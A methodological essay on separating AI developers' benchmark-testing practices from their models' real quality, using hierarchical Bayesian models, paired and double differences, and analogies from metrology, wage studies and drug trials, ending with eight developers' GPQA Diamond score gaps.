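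The more γ_eb varies, the less a developer's offset on one benchmark predicts its offset on another. Across developers, the correlation between the offsets λ_e + γ_eb on two benchmarks is τ²/(τ² + σ_γ²), where σ_γ is the standard deviation of γ_eb. If τ is 0.2 and σ_γ is 0.4, the correlation is 0.2, and a developer's offset on a multiple-choice exam would be a poor guide to its offset on an agentic benchmark. Developers' and independent scores match closely on GPQA Diamond but differ by five points on average elsewhere, which suggests that σ_γ is not small.

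An evaluation may have been run by someone other than whoever published the score. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the competing models' scores from other reports, and they reran the competitors under a common setup in only eight. Reuel and colleagues label each score as first-party, third-party or collaborative. The analyst has to decide how to treat the collaborative scores, since s_em has no value for them.

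### Why each developer needs its own own-model effect

Suppose a developer scores its own model at 83% and other companies' models at 71%, while outside evaluators score them at 80% and 70%. The developer's model leads by 12 points in the developer's runs and by 10 in the outside runs, so the own-model effect is 2 points. Subtracting one lead from the other removes both the developer's general leniency and the real quality of its model.

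*K-Bench* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that judge other models' work. Two of its three judges were also among the models tested. One of them, grok-4.5, favoured its own work by a negligible 0.11. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol may have favoured another OpenAI model, which it ranked second of nine while both other judges ranked it fourth.

Judges that grade their own work are in a similar position to developers, and there is more data on these judges. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that process images and text graded their own conversations and one another's. After the researchers subtracted each judge's generosity and each model's quality, self-grading added 2.6 points on average and 12.9 points for the weakest model.

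Other researchers found no average effect but large differences between judges. The ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) showed no significant average preference for their own work, but the effect's standard deviation across judges was 0.41 to 0.63, depending on which quality they rated. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), some judges overrated their own answers and others underrated them, so the effects cancelled out in the pooled estimate.

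A single own-model coefficient for all developers could likewise be near zero even if some developers' effects were large. The model therefore gives each developer its own effect, ω_e, and estimates the mean and spread of these effects.

### What shared items do

When two evaluators run the same model on the same items, θ_m and β_i are the same for both and cancel in the difference. The model's particular strengths and weaknesses, which the equation leaves out, are considerable, and they cancel too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a Bayesian model to agents' results and estimates that a task's difficulty varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.88, on the scale where the Bayesian model's terms add up. It also estimates a standard deviation of 0.52 for how much a whole benchmark suits one model better than another.

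If ρ_r is negligible, the only random error left in the difference is the inconsistency of the model's answers. Let v be the average within-item variance, which is p(1 − p) averaged over the n items. If the evaluators average R₁ and R₂ runs, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(v/n) × (1/R₁ + 1/R₂).

Suppose a benchmark has 198 items, like GPQA Diamond, and v is 0.04. A model would have this v if it always got 72% of the items right, always got 12% wrong and had an even chance on each of the remaining 16%, for an average score of 80%. With 8 and 16 runs, the variance is (0.04/198) × (1/8 + 1/16), or 0.000038, and the standard error is 0.62 percentage points.

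The usual error bar on a single score is much wider because it includes the uncertainty from sampling the items from a larger set of similar questions. At 80% accuracy, the total variance of an answer is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, of which 0.12 is variation between items and 0.04 is variation between runs on the same item. With 8 runs of 198 items, the standard error of the score is √((0.12 + 0.04/8)/198), or 2.5 points.

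| Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Difference on the same items, 8 and 16 runs | 0.62 |
| Difference on the same items, one run each | 2.0 |
| Single score as an estimate for similar questions, 8 runs | 2.5 |
| Difference on two separate samples of 198 items, 8 and 16 runs | 3.5 |

Choosing the wrong row can hide a real offset. An analyst who combined both evaluators' published error bars as if they were independent would get an uncertainty of 3.5 points instead of 0.62. If offsets were typically 2 points, the shrinkage factor would be 0.24 instead of 0.91, and the model would attribute most of the gap to noise.

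Shared items also remove the problem of similar questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) found that on four sets of security tests, standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If our 198 items were equivalent to only 99 independent ones, the standard error of a single score would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 points. The standard error of the paired difference would stay at 0.62, because the items' difficulties cancel whether or not they are related.

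Two evaluators' results may also differ on particular items, for instance if one answer-checker rejects a correct answer written as a fraction. These differences don't cancel, and they shouldn't, because they are real differences between the evaluators on that benchmark. The calculation requires both scores to cover the same items, so if one evaluator skipped some, the analyst should drop them from both scores.

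The value of v varies with the benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. An agent this inconsistent would have a v well above 0.04, and evaluators would need more runs or more items to reach the same precision.

The same v also determines an offset's size in percentage points, because a small offset in log-odds changes the score by about v times the offset. In the 198-item example, an offset of 0.2 raises the even-chance items to 55% but the whole score by only 0.8 points. If every item had an 80% chance, the same offset would raise the score by 3 points. An analyst should therefore estimate offsets in log-odds and convert them to points separately for each benchmark.

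### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

Several research groups have already fitted hierarchical models to AI evaluations, mostly to better estimate what AI systems can do. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper works through three cases.

The first case evaluates Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all answers would be about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning items. The hierarchical model treats the two domains as draws from one distribution and estimates overall performance as midway between them. An uneven mix of benchmarks could skew an evaluator's average offset in the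 same way, so the model should treat benchmarks hierarchically too.

In the second case, Luettgau and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, nesting four benchmarks within the two domains and the domains within each model. GPT-4o did better on two of the benchmarks. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, GPT-4o's interval was 47% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 34% to 40%.

The third case covers 11,650 attempts by four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents with tools. For most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model, with terms for the AI model, the task, its difficulty level and the amount of reasoning, did not fit this pattern well. Luettgau and colleagues got a better fit with a beta-binomial model, which lets each success probability vary around its predicted value and so allows for many success rates of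 zero or one. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

None of the three cases has a term for the evaluator. Luettgau and colleagues mention the developer only as a possible way to group similar models. Their data couldn't reveal an evaluator's offset anyway, because the UK AI Security Institute ran every test. A footnote to the institute's web summary, *HiBayES*, points this out and makes no claims about developers' reported scores.

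The 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares four ways of computing uncertainty: simple confidence intervals, two kinds of bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates, which could make AI models seem to differ when they did not. One of the bootstraps resampled whole groups of items, but its estimates shifted greatly with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability matters for developer offsets because most developers have few matched scores. The comparison still concerned AI models' performance and included no evaluator term.

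The NIST guidance on AI evaluation is the closest to the first two terms of the equation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out that guidance in full and analyses 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual exam Global-MMLU Lite. Its generalised linear mixed model, a regression in which some effects come from a common distribution, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty.

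Question writers' own difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulties that NIST estimated for GPQA Diamond, so an analyst has to estimate β_i from the models' answers. NIST also found that the usual formula for error bars gave intervals that were much too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The formula was valid for accuracy on similar questions, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals. In the 198-item example with 8 runs, the correct standard error for the benchmark's own questions is 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for similar questions.

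*Benchmarks as Random Variables* adds the beta-binomial idea to a model of ability and difficulty, using data from AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents' tool use. Allowing for extra scatter between runs hardly changed the ranking of agents, but it showed that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty. The 0.62 points calculated above would be too small if runs had this extra scatter.

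### Judges as laboratories

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to including a laboratory effect. It treats a score as the sum of a model's mean, an effect of the question, an effect of the particular answer, a judge's offset and a residual. Five language models each answered the questions and judged all five models' answers. One of the two benchmarks was MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions, with answers marked from 1 to 10.

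Averaging each judge's marks over the five models and subtracting the overall mean of 8.22 gives these offsets:

| Judge | Average mark | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.99 | +0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.79 | +0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.96 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.79 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.55 | −0.66 |

More data from one judge can't remove that judge's offset. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variances for questions, answers and residual add up to 1.27. Averaging over 80 questions reduces this to 0.016 but leaves the variance between judges at 0.34. If one randomly chosen judge marks everything, the choice of judge accounts for more than 95% of the variance of the final score. Ten answers to each question would reduce only the 0.016, to about 0.009.

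Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to rotate the judges across the questions so that the judges' offsets cancel. The offsets sum to zero by definition, so any bias that all five judges share goes into the model's mean, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Metrologists' consensus values have the same weakness.

Their model has no own-model term, but their published averages allow a rough check. Qwen gave its own answers an average of 8.02 and the other models' answers 7.94. The other four judges gave Qwen's answers an average of 6.91 and the rest 8.62. The double difference is 0.08 + 1.71, or about 1.8 marks in favour of Qwen's own answers.

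Qwen gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so this apparently strong self-preference may only reflect an inability to tell good answers from bad ones, which would make it overrate any weak model, including itself. The 12.9-point self-grading effect for the weakest model in *Composition, Not Conversation* may have the same explanation. The double difference measures an own-model effect only if an evaluator's offset is otherwise the same for strong and weak models. This assumption is doubtful for developers, since a good scaffold tends to help weaker models more.

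### No published fit of a developer term

As of December 2026, no published model of benchmark scores appears to have a term for the developer as evaluator. The existing models have the following grouping levels.

| Model | Grouping levels | Term for who ran the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Model, domain, subdomain, task, difficulty, reasoning effort | None |
| Keller and colleagues | Model, question | None |
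| *Benchmarks as Random Variables* | Agent, task | None |
| *Agent Evaluation Reliability* | Benchmark, task, model, scaffold | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Question, answer, judge | None, but the judge term is similar |
| Dubois and colleagues | Grader, grader type, model, item | None, but the grader terms are similar |

Dubois and colleagues provide the best template because their statistical model includes both a grader offset and a grader-by-model term that can detect graders who favour their own models. But their examples use simulated data, and the graders mark existing answers. An AI developer also chooses the prompt, settings and scaffold, so its offset could be larger than a grader's and have more causes.

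*AI Cartography* (2026) includes a "contributor" effect, which the researchers took from leaderboard records. This effect would be an evaluator offset only for contributors who ran the benchmarks themselves. For those who only submitted models for a leaderboard to test, it would reflect the quality of their models.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) comes closest to fitting the interlaboratory model to real first-party and third-party scores. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. In one analysis, they added 824 scores from Artificial Analysis on 13 benchmarks, matching each to a developer's score for the same model and benchmark.

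For each benchmark, Lin and Lin fit a curve that gives the expected score at each level of ability. Where both sources had scores, they fit a separate curve for each source. The gap between the two curves would estimate the average first-party offset on that benchmark, but they were studying how to weight benchmarks and do not report it.

Even this gap would not distinguish one developer from another, because all developers share a curve. Part of an individual developer's offset would appear in the residuals, the differences between its scores and the curve. The rest would go into the estimated ability of its models, since those estimates are based mostly on the developer's own scores. Whether any data can separate a developer's practice from its models' quality depends on the design of the comparison as well as the equation.

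### Harness settings as covariates

To help explain why an evaluator's scores are high, an analyst who knows the settings of each run can add them to the equation as covariates, which are measured variables with their own coefficients. This adds a term such as c × h to the log-odds, where h is 1 for runs with a particular harness and c is that harness's effect.

This changes the meaning of λ_e and ω_e. Suppose a developer's scores are 6 points above those of outside evaluators, and the developer always uses a harness that adds 4 points. The developer's offset is 6 points without the covariate and 2 points with it, because the harness explains the other 4.

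A reader who wants to know what score an independent evaluator would get should use the 6-point figure, because the harness is part of the developer's practice. A reader looking for undisclosed differences, such as lenient marking, should use the 2-point figure. Metrologists similarly have to choose whether to include a laboratory's recognised errors in the model.

To estimate c, the data must include runs that differ in harness but not in evaluator, such as ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. If a developer used only one harness and no other developer used it, the model could not separate the developer's offset from the harness's effect.

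A single coefficient may also be too simple. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a regression with one coefficient for each model, one for each harness, and a random effect for each benchmark. The range of the model coefficients was 5.2 times that of the harness coefficients, so the choice of model mattered much more on average. But the regression assumes that each harness adds the same amount to every model's score.

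*MedicalHarness* (2026) drops that assumption. The researchers ran every model with every harness several times and divided the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, the combination of the two and repeated runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* also allows for combinations, and estimates a standard deviation of 0.55 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.79) for how well a scaffold suits a particular model on a particular benchmark. An increase of one standard deviation would raise a 50% chance of success on an item by about 13 percentage points. A developer that builds a harness around its own models could gain this much without any leniency in marking, and a statistical model with only an average harness effect would count the gain as an own-model effect.

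Developers must also report their settings, but Reuel and colleagues found that they often leave out even the basic ones. An unreported setting can't enter the model as a covariate, so its effect stays in the developer's offset. A large unexplained offset could therefore come entirely from an unreported temperature or reasoning level.

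## Can a developer's evaluation practice be told apart from the quality of its models?

If a developer tests only its own models and nobody else tests them, its scores aren't enough to tell whether the models are good or the testing inflates their scores. In the log-odds equation, each score depends on the model's ability plus the developer's offset. Raising all the abilities and lowering the offset by the same amount leaves every predicted score unchanged. A hierarchical Bayesian model will still produce an estimate of the offset, with an interval, but both come almost entirely from the prior.

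An analyst can use runs by other evaluators to separate a developer's evaluation practice from the quality of its models. The runs needed depend on whether the analyst wants to estimate the developer's whole offset or only the own-model effect.

### One score with two explanations

For simplicity, this example uses percentage points, and "offset" covers everything a developer's runs add to its own models' scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 points for models' abilities, 2 for developers' offsets and 2 for the random error in a score. A developer reports a score 10 points above average. The three variances add up to 64 + 4 + 4 = 72, and each part gets a share of the 10 points in proportion to its variance:

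- ability: 64/72 × 10 = 8.89
- offset: 4/72 × 10 = 0.56
- error: 4/72 × 10 = 0.56

The posterior variance of the offset is 4 − 4²/72, or 3.78, which gives a standard deviation of 1.94. The standard deviation was 2 before the analyst saw the score, so the score provides almost no information about the offset. Repeating the run hardly helps, because even unlimited runs, which would eliminate the error, would only move the estimate to 0.59 and leave the standard deviation at 1.94.

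Different priors divide the same 10 points very differently.

| Spread of abilities | Spread of offsets | Estimated offset | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.72 | 4.24 |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.89 | 2.67 |

All three priors predict that scores will have a standard deviation of √72, or 8.5 points. Scores from a thousand developers with one model each would therefore fit all three priors equally well. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) explains that some uncertainty about an unidentifiable quantity generally remains even with infinite data, unless the prior removes it.

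Scores for more of the developer's models don't solve the problem by themselves, because the estimated offset still depends on what the analyst assumes about ability. Suppose 16 of the developer's models average 10 points above the overall mean. If the analyst assumes that every developer's models come from the same distribution of ability, the average ability of 16 models has a variance of only 64/16, or 4, and the estimated offset rises to 4.8 points. Under that assumption, 16 models this good would be an unlikely coincidence, so the calculation attributes nearly half of the lead to generous testing.

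But some developers build better models than others. Suppose developers' average abilities have a standard deviation of 6 points, and models from one developer have a standard deviation of 5.3 around that developer's average, so the total standard deviation is still 8. The estimated offset is then 0.95, and even with unlimited models it would be only 1.0. The distribution of θ_m in the equation should have a separate mean for each developer, because otherwise the analysis may attribute high scores to generous evaluation when the developer's models are better.

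### Workers who change firms

Labour economists have the same problem with wages. A firm may have high average pay because it pays generously or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) describes the standard solution, which models the logarithm of a wage as the sum of a worker effect, a firm effect, the effects of measured characteristics, and chance. If a firm's workers never leave and it never hires anyone new, its effect cannot be separated from its workers' effects. When workers move between two firms, their change in pay shows the difference between the firms' effects.

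In this analogy, the AI model is the worker and the evaluator is the firm, so a model that two evaluators have run is like a worker who has worked at two firms.

Separating a developer's evaluation practice from the quality of its models can greatly change the conclusion. In the United States from 2007 to 2013, differences between firms accounted for 39% of the variance in log annual earnings, but firm effects accounted for only 10%. Most of the difference between firms came from which workers they employed. No comparable breakdown exists for AI developers, but it would be unsurprising if differences in their scores also mostly reflected their models.

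Two assumptions of the wage model are doubtful for AI evaluations. The first is that a firm raises every worker's pay by the same percentage, which rules out anything like an own-model effect. The second is that chance variation in wages is unrelated to who works where. An outside evaluator would violate the second assumption by retesting models because their published scores look surprisingly high. Such scores tend to contain lucky errors, so the retests would tend to be lower even if the developer had no offset.

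### What each added run identifies

Suppose developer A has model a, developer B has model b, and T is an outside evaluator with no models of its own. All of them use the same items from one benchmark. Ignoring chance, and counting any benchmark-specific offset as part of λ, the possible scores are:

- y_Aa = θ_a + λ_A + ω_A
- y_Ab = θ_b + λ_A
- y_Ba = θ_a + λ_B
- y_Bb = θ_b + λ_B + ω_B
- y_Ta = θ_a + λ_T
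- y_Tb = θ_b + λ_T

Subtracting scores for the same model removes its ability.

| Runs | Difference | What it equals |
|---|---|---|
| A and T run a | y_Aa − y_Ta | λ_A + ω_A − λ_T |
| A and T run b | y_Ab − y_Tb | λ_A − λ_T |
| A and B run both models | (y_Aa − y_Ab) − (y_Ba − y_Bb) | ω_A + ω_B |
| A and T run both models | (y_Aa − y_Ab) − (y_Ta − y_Tb) | ω_A |

**One outside run of developer A's model** shows how much higher A's published score is than outside evaluator T's, which is A's whole offset minus T's. It doesn't show whether A's score for B's model would exceed T's by the same amount, or whether A's score for its own model is too high or T's is too low.

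In the earlier example, suppose an outside evaluator scores the same model 3 points lower than the developer does, and the evaluator's offset and random error also each have a standard deviation of 2.

| Data | Estimated developer offset | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's score only | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| One outside evaluator, one run each | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| One outside evaluator, unlimited runs each | 1.76 | 1.39 |
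| Four outside evaluators, unlimited runs each | 2.49 | 0.89 |

In the last row, the developer's score differs from the average of the four by 3 points. Once extra runs stop helping, only more evaluators can reduce the uncertainty, as in interlaboratory comparisons.

**Two developers that run both models** form a crossed design, in which every evaluator runs every model. Suppose developer A scores its own model, a, at 84 and developer B's model, b, at 76, while B scores them at 82 and 78. Model a leads by 8 points in A's runs and by 4 in B's, so the two own-model effects add up to 4 points. These scores don't show how the 4 points split between the developers. If neither effect is negative, model a's true lead could be anywhere from 4 points, if the whole effect is A's, to 8 points, if it is all B's.

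**An outside evaluator that also runs both models** makes it possible to separate the true lead from the own-model effects. If the evaluator, T, scores the models at 80 and 75, the true lead is 5 points, so A's own-model effect is 3 and B's is 1. The remaining differences show that, relative to T's runs, A's runs add 1 point to any model's score and B's add 2. A third developer could replace T, since neither model is its own. It might score its competitors' models low, but the effect would cancel if it were equal for both.

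The double difference contains the random errors of four scores instead of two. For the 198-item benchmark from the previous section, with 8 runs by the developer and 16 by the outside evaluator, its standard error is about 0.87 points, compared with 0.62 for a single difference. An error of 0.87 points is small enough to detect an own-model effect of 3 points on one benchmark.

### Own-product effects in drug trials and AI judging

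Drug companies also test their own products, and other researchers often test the same drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. One comparison was between the antidepressant paroxetine and a placebo:

| Trials | Patients who responded to paroxetine | Patients who responded to the placebo | Difference (points) |
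|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by paroxetine's maker | 47% | 31% | 16 |
| Not sponsored by its maker | 25% | 23% | 2 |

The paroxetine result was 22 points higher in the sponsored trials, but the placebo result was also 8 points higher. The double difference subtracts those 8 points, leaving 14 points specific to the sponsor's drug. It removes a developer's general leniency in the same way.

Across all published trials, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was the sponsor, about half the average advantage of 0.35. The effect was 0.16 in drug pairs with at least one unsponsored trial, and 0.25 when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials. The equations predict a larger effect in the industry-funded trials because a comparison of two rival sponsors contains both of their own-product effects. The 0.25 is less than double the 0.16, but the two sets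 of drugs also differed. Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to selective publication, so these figures don't measure how generously companies ran their trials.

When an analyst chooses the wrong difference to measure an AI judge's bias, the result can mostly reflect the quality of the models' answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open-weight models chose the better of two answers from different families. A natural measure of bias is how much more often a judge chooses its own family's answers than other families' answers. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers. It was 16 percentage points for Qwen's judge and essentially zero for Yi's, mostly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were not.

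Awuni and colleagues then compared how different judges rated answers from the same model family. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges did, and Yi's judge favored Yi's answers by the same margin. One subtraction is enough here because each comparison has one winner, so a judge can't favor all the answers. An evaluator can raise every benchmark score, however, so comparing developers requires the double difference.

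Ranking has the same advantage as choosing a winner. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. All eight models favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

Even with the answer held fixed, the remaining difference may not be favouritism. A weak model may overrate its own answers only because it is a poor judge, as with Qwen in the study by Zhu and colleagues. The best model can also seem to favour itself if it is the best judge and ranks its answers first while less reliable judges sometimes place them lower. Differences in judging ability explain less of the effect for models of middling quality, so finding it in all eight judges suggests that some of it is real favouritism.

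Self-preference may be smaller than measured. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that judges' uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

### Chains of comparisons

As with the laboratories that measured different thermometers, two evaluators don't need to have run the same model if other evaluators connect them. If A and T have both run model a, and T and a second outside evaluator, U, have both run model c, then

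(y_Aa − y_Ta) + (y_Tc − y_Uc) = λ_A + ω_A − λ_U.

T's offset cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A design is connected if such a chain links every pair of evaluators. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a procedure for finding a connected group. For AI evaluations, it would start with one model, add every evaluator that ran it, then every model those evaluators ran, and continue until nothing new appears. The analyst can't compare offsets across separate groups without relying on the prior.

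A long chain gives a noisy comparison because every link adds random error. In wage data, estimates are noisy for firms with few workers who changed firms, and the variance of these estimates overstates how much firms really differ. Similarly, an analyst who estimated each developer's offset from a few matched scores and then took the standard deviation of those estimates would overestimate τ.

A link also fails if the linking evaluator changes its practice between runs. In the chain above, T's offset doesn't cancel if T updated its harness between running model a and model c. CCPR, the international committee for measurements of light, generally requires two link laboratories when it connects a regional comparison to a global one. It wants them to have small random errors and a measurement scale that stays stable between the two comparisons. With two links, the organisers can also check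 one against the other.

A connected design isn't always enough to estimate own-model effects. A and B's crossed runs are connected, but they give only the sum of their two own-model effects. If a developer runs only its own models, outside tests of those models can't separate its own-model effect from its general leniency, however many there are. To separate the two, the developer has to run at least one model that isn't its own.

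### An offset that every evaluator shares

Even in a fully crossed design, evaluators can't detect an offset that they all share, just as laboratories can't detect a shared bias. Thang and Nguyen (2010), in *Degrees of Equivalence in a Key Comparison*, give a laboratory's expected distance from the reference value as

b_i − Σ w_j b_j,

where b_i is the laboratory's offset and the weights w_j add up to 1. An amount common to every offset therefore cancels.

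Adding outside evaluators does not remove an error they all share. In the earlier example, the developer's score was 3 points above theirs. With unlimited evaluators and runs, the estimated offset would be 3 points and its standard deviation zero. But suppose all the outside evaluators use one harness that wrongly rejects some correct answers and lowers a model's score by 2 points, while the developer's harness does not. The developer's runs are then only 1 point too high. The estimate would be off by 2 points despite its zero standard deviation, because the analysis assumes that the outside evaluators' offsets average zero.

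Some questions don't depend on this assumption. According to *Critical Assessment of Current Practice in the Analysis of Key Comparison Data* (Toman and Elster, 2013), the differences between pairs of laboratories are enough to sort them into groups whose members agree with one another. An analyst could likewise show that a developer's scores differ from those of five outside evaluators who agree among themselves, without knowing which side is right.

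To find out which side is right, the analyst needs information from outside the comparison. In the model of Clare and colleagues, the constraint on the offsets can take known offsets into account. An analyst could learn about an AI evaluator's offset by running a file of answers, exactly 80% of them correct, through the evaluator's answer-checker. A result of 77% would show that the checker lowers scores by about 3 points on answers like these. This would be like giving a laboratory a sample of known composition.

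Such a check covers only the marking. Prompts, tools and reasoning effort may have no correct setting to compare with, because a standard setup and one that gets the most out of a model measure different things.

### Contamination and training for the test

A benchmark is contaminated if its items were in the model's training data. The model may then answer from memory and score higher than it would on new questions of the same kind. Developers can also train a model on material that closely resembles a benchmark without including the items themselves. Both raise the model's ability on that benchmark, no matter who runs it.

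Suppose a model would score 70% on new questions, and contamination adds 8 points on the published ones. The developer measures 79% and an outside evaluator measures 78%. The evaluation offset is the 1-point difference, which excludes the 8 points because contamination raises both scores equally. A close match between first-party and third-party scores, like the one on GPQA Diamond, is therefore no evidence that a benchmark is free of contamination. To look for contamination, an evaluator would have to compare the model's scores on the published questions with its scores on new questions of equal difficulty.

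The cancellation requires both evaluators to use the same items. If the outside evaluator had written its own version of the test, it would have reported a score of 70% in this example. The 9-point gap would suggest that the developer evaluated its model very generously, although 8 of those points would not come from how the developer ran the benchmark.

Training for a test can also raise scores more in one harness than in another. A developer may train its model inside its own scaffold, which makes the model better at using that scaffold's tools. An outside evaluator with a different scaffold would measure only part of the improvement. The rest would appear as an own-model effect, as would the gain from a harness built around the model.

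### Job training centres and their local conditions

Researchers who evaluate social programmes have recently tested Bayesian methods on a similar problem. Job Corps is a US programme that trains disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 at centres. The earnings of a centre's trainees depend on how well the centre teaches, on local jobs and on who enrols. In the National Job Corps Study, researchers randomly assigned applicants at about 100 centres to the programme or a control group. The control group shows what people at that centre would earn without the programme, much as an outside evaluator's run shows what a model scores without the developer's practice.

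A centre's impact is the average earnings of its treatment group minus those of its control group. But the impact partly reflects local conditions, since it tends to be smaller where the control group earns more. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each centre's impact with the impact expected at centres with similar participants and control-group earnings, and attributes the difference to the centre.

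The obvious procedure is to calculate each centre's averages and then fit a regression of impact on control-group earnings. The regression treats the averages as exact, which causes what Huang and colleagues call plug-in bias. A control group that happens to earn too much makes local conditions look better and the impact look smaller, so chance alone creates a negative relationship. With control-group earnings as the only predictor, and many sites, the slope approaches

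(c − s²)/(V + s²),

where V is the variance of the true control-group averages, c is their covariance with the true impacts, and s² is the variance of the random error in a control-group average. The correct slope is c/V. Adding more sites doesn't remove the bias, because it depends on s², which falls only when each site has more participants.

An analyst of AI scores could easily make this mistake. Epoch AI found that scaffolds affect weaker models more, so an analyst might naturally regress the gap between first-party and third-party scores on the third-party score. Suppose the true gap is the same for all models, the standard deviation of their abilities is 8 points, and the third-party scores have a random error of 4 points. The slope will be −16/(64 + 16), or −0.2, so a model that scores 20 points lower than another will seem to gain 4 points more from its developer's testing. With a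 random error of 2 points, this false difference falls to 1.2 points. Running each model more times would reduce it further, but adding more models to the regression would not.

Huang and colleagues' Bayesian model estimates the true averages together with its other parameters. They tested it on simulated trials with 100 or 1,000 sites and 100 or 1,000 participants per site. With 100 participants per site, its typical error was about 13% to 23% lower than that of the plug-in regression. With 1,000 participants per site, the two methods' errors were closer, and the number of sites made little difference.

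The Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals from an earlier two-step method contained it only about 75% to 85% of the time in most of the simulations, and 50% to 70% in some with few but large sites. A version of the Bayesian model that uses only each site's summary statistics also had accurate intervals, though its estimates were usually less precise. This version is the most relevant to AI evaluations because analysts often have only the published scores.

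If centres in prosperous areas generally teach better, the adjustment wrongly attributes their better teaching to the area. Similarly, if the developers with the best models also build the best scaffolds, adjusting their offsets for model quality would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

When Huang and colleagues reanalysed data from 10,001 participants at 100 Job Corps centres, the centres' estimated impacts on weekly earnings had a standard deviation of $5.00. After adjustment for local conditions, it was $2.50. One of the centres with the largest impacts was slightly less effective than expected for its conditions. Only two centres had more than a 50% probability of being among the most effective 30%, and only one of being among the least effective 30%. Half of the centres had fewer than 86 participants, so even with a randomised control group at every centre, there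 was too little data to say much about most of them individually.

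## What does the model say about eight developers' scores?

In one published table, Epoch AI compares a self-reported GPQA Diamond score from each of eight developers with the score from Epoch's own run of the same benchmark. This is the simplest design that can identify a developer's whole offset relative to an outside evaluator. An analyst can fit the hierarchical model to these eight pairs by hand.

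### Eight gaps and eight tests

The oldest model dates from July 2024 and the other seven from 2025. For each developer, Epoch AI chose the best-performing model that it had also run itself, and took the developer's self-reported score from a release paper, blog post or model documentation. The gap is the self-reported score minus the independent one, and the standard errors are for the independent scores.

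| Developer | Model | Self-reported (%) | Independent (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
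| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

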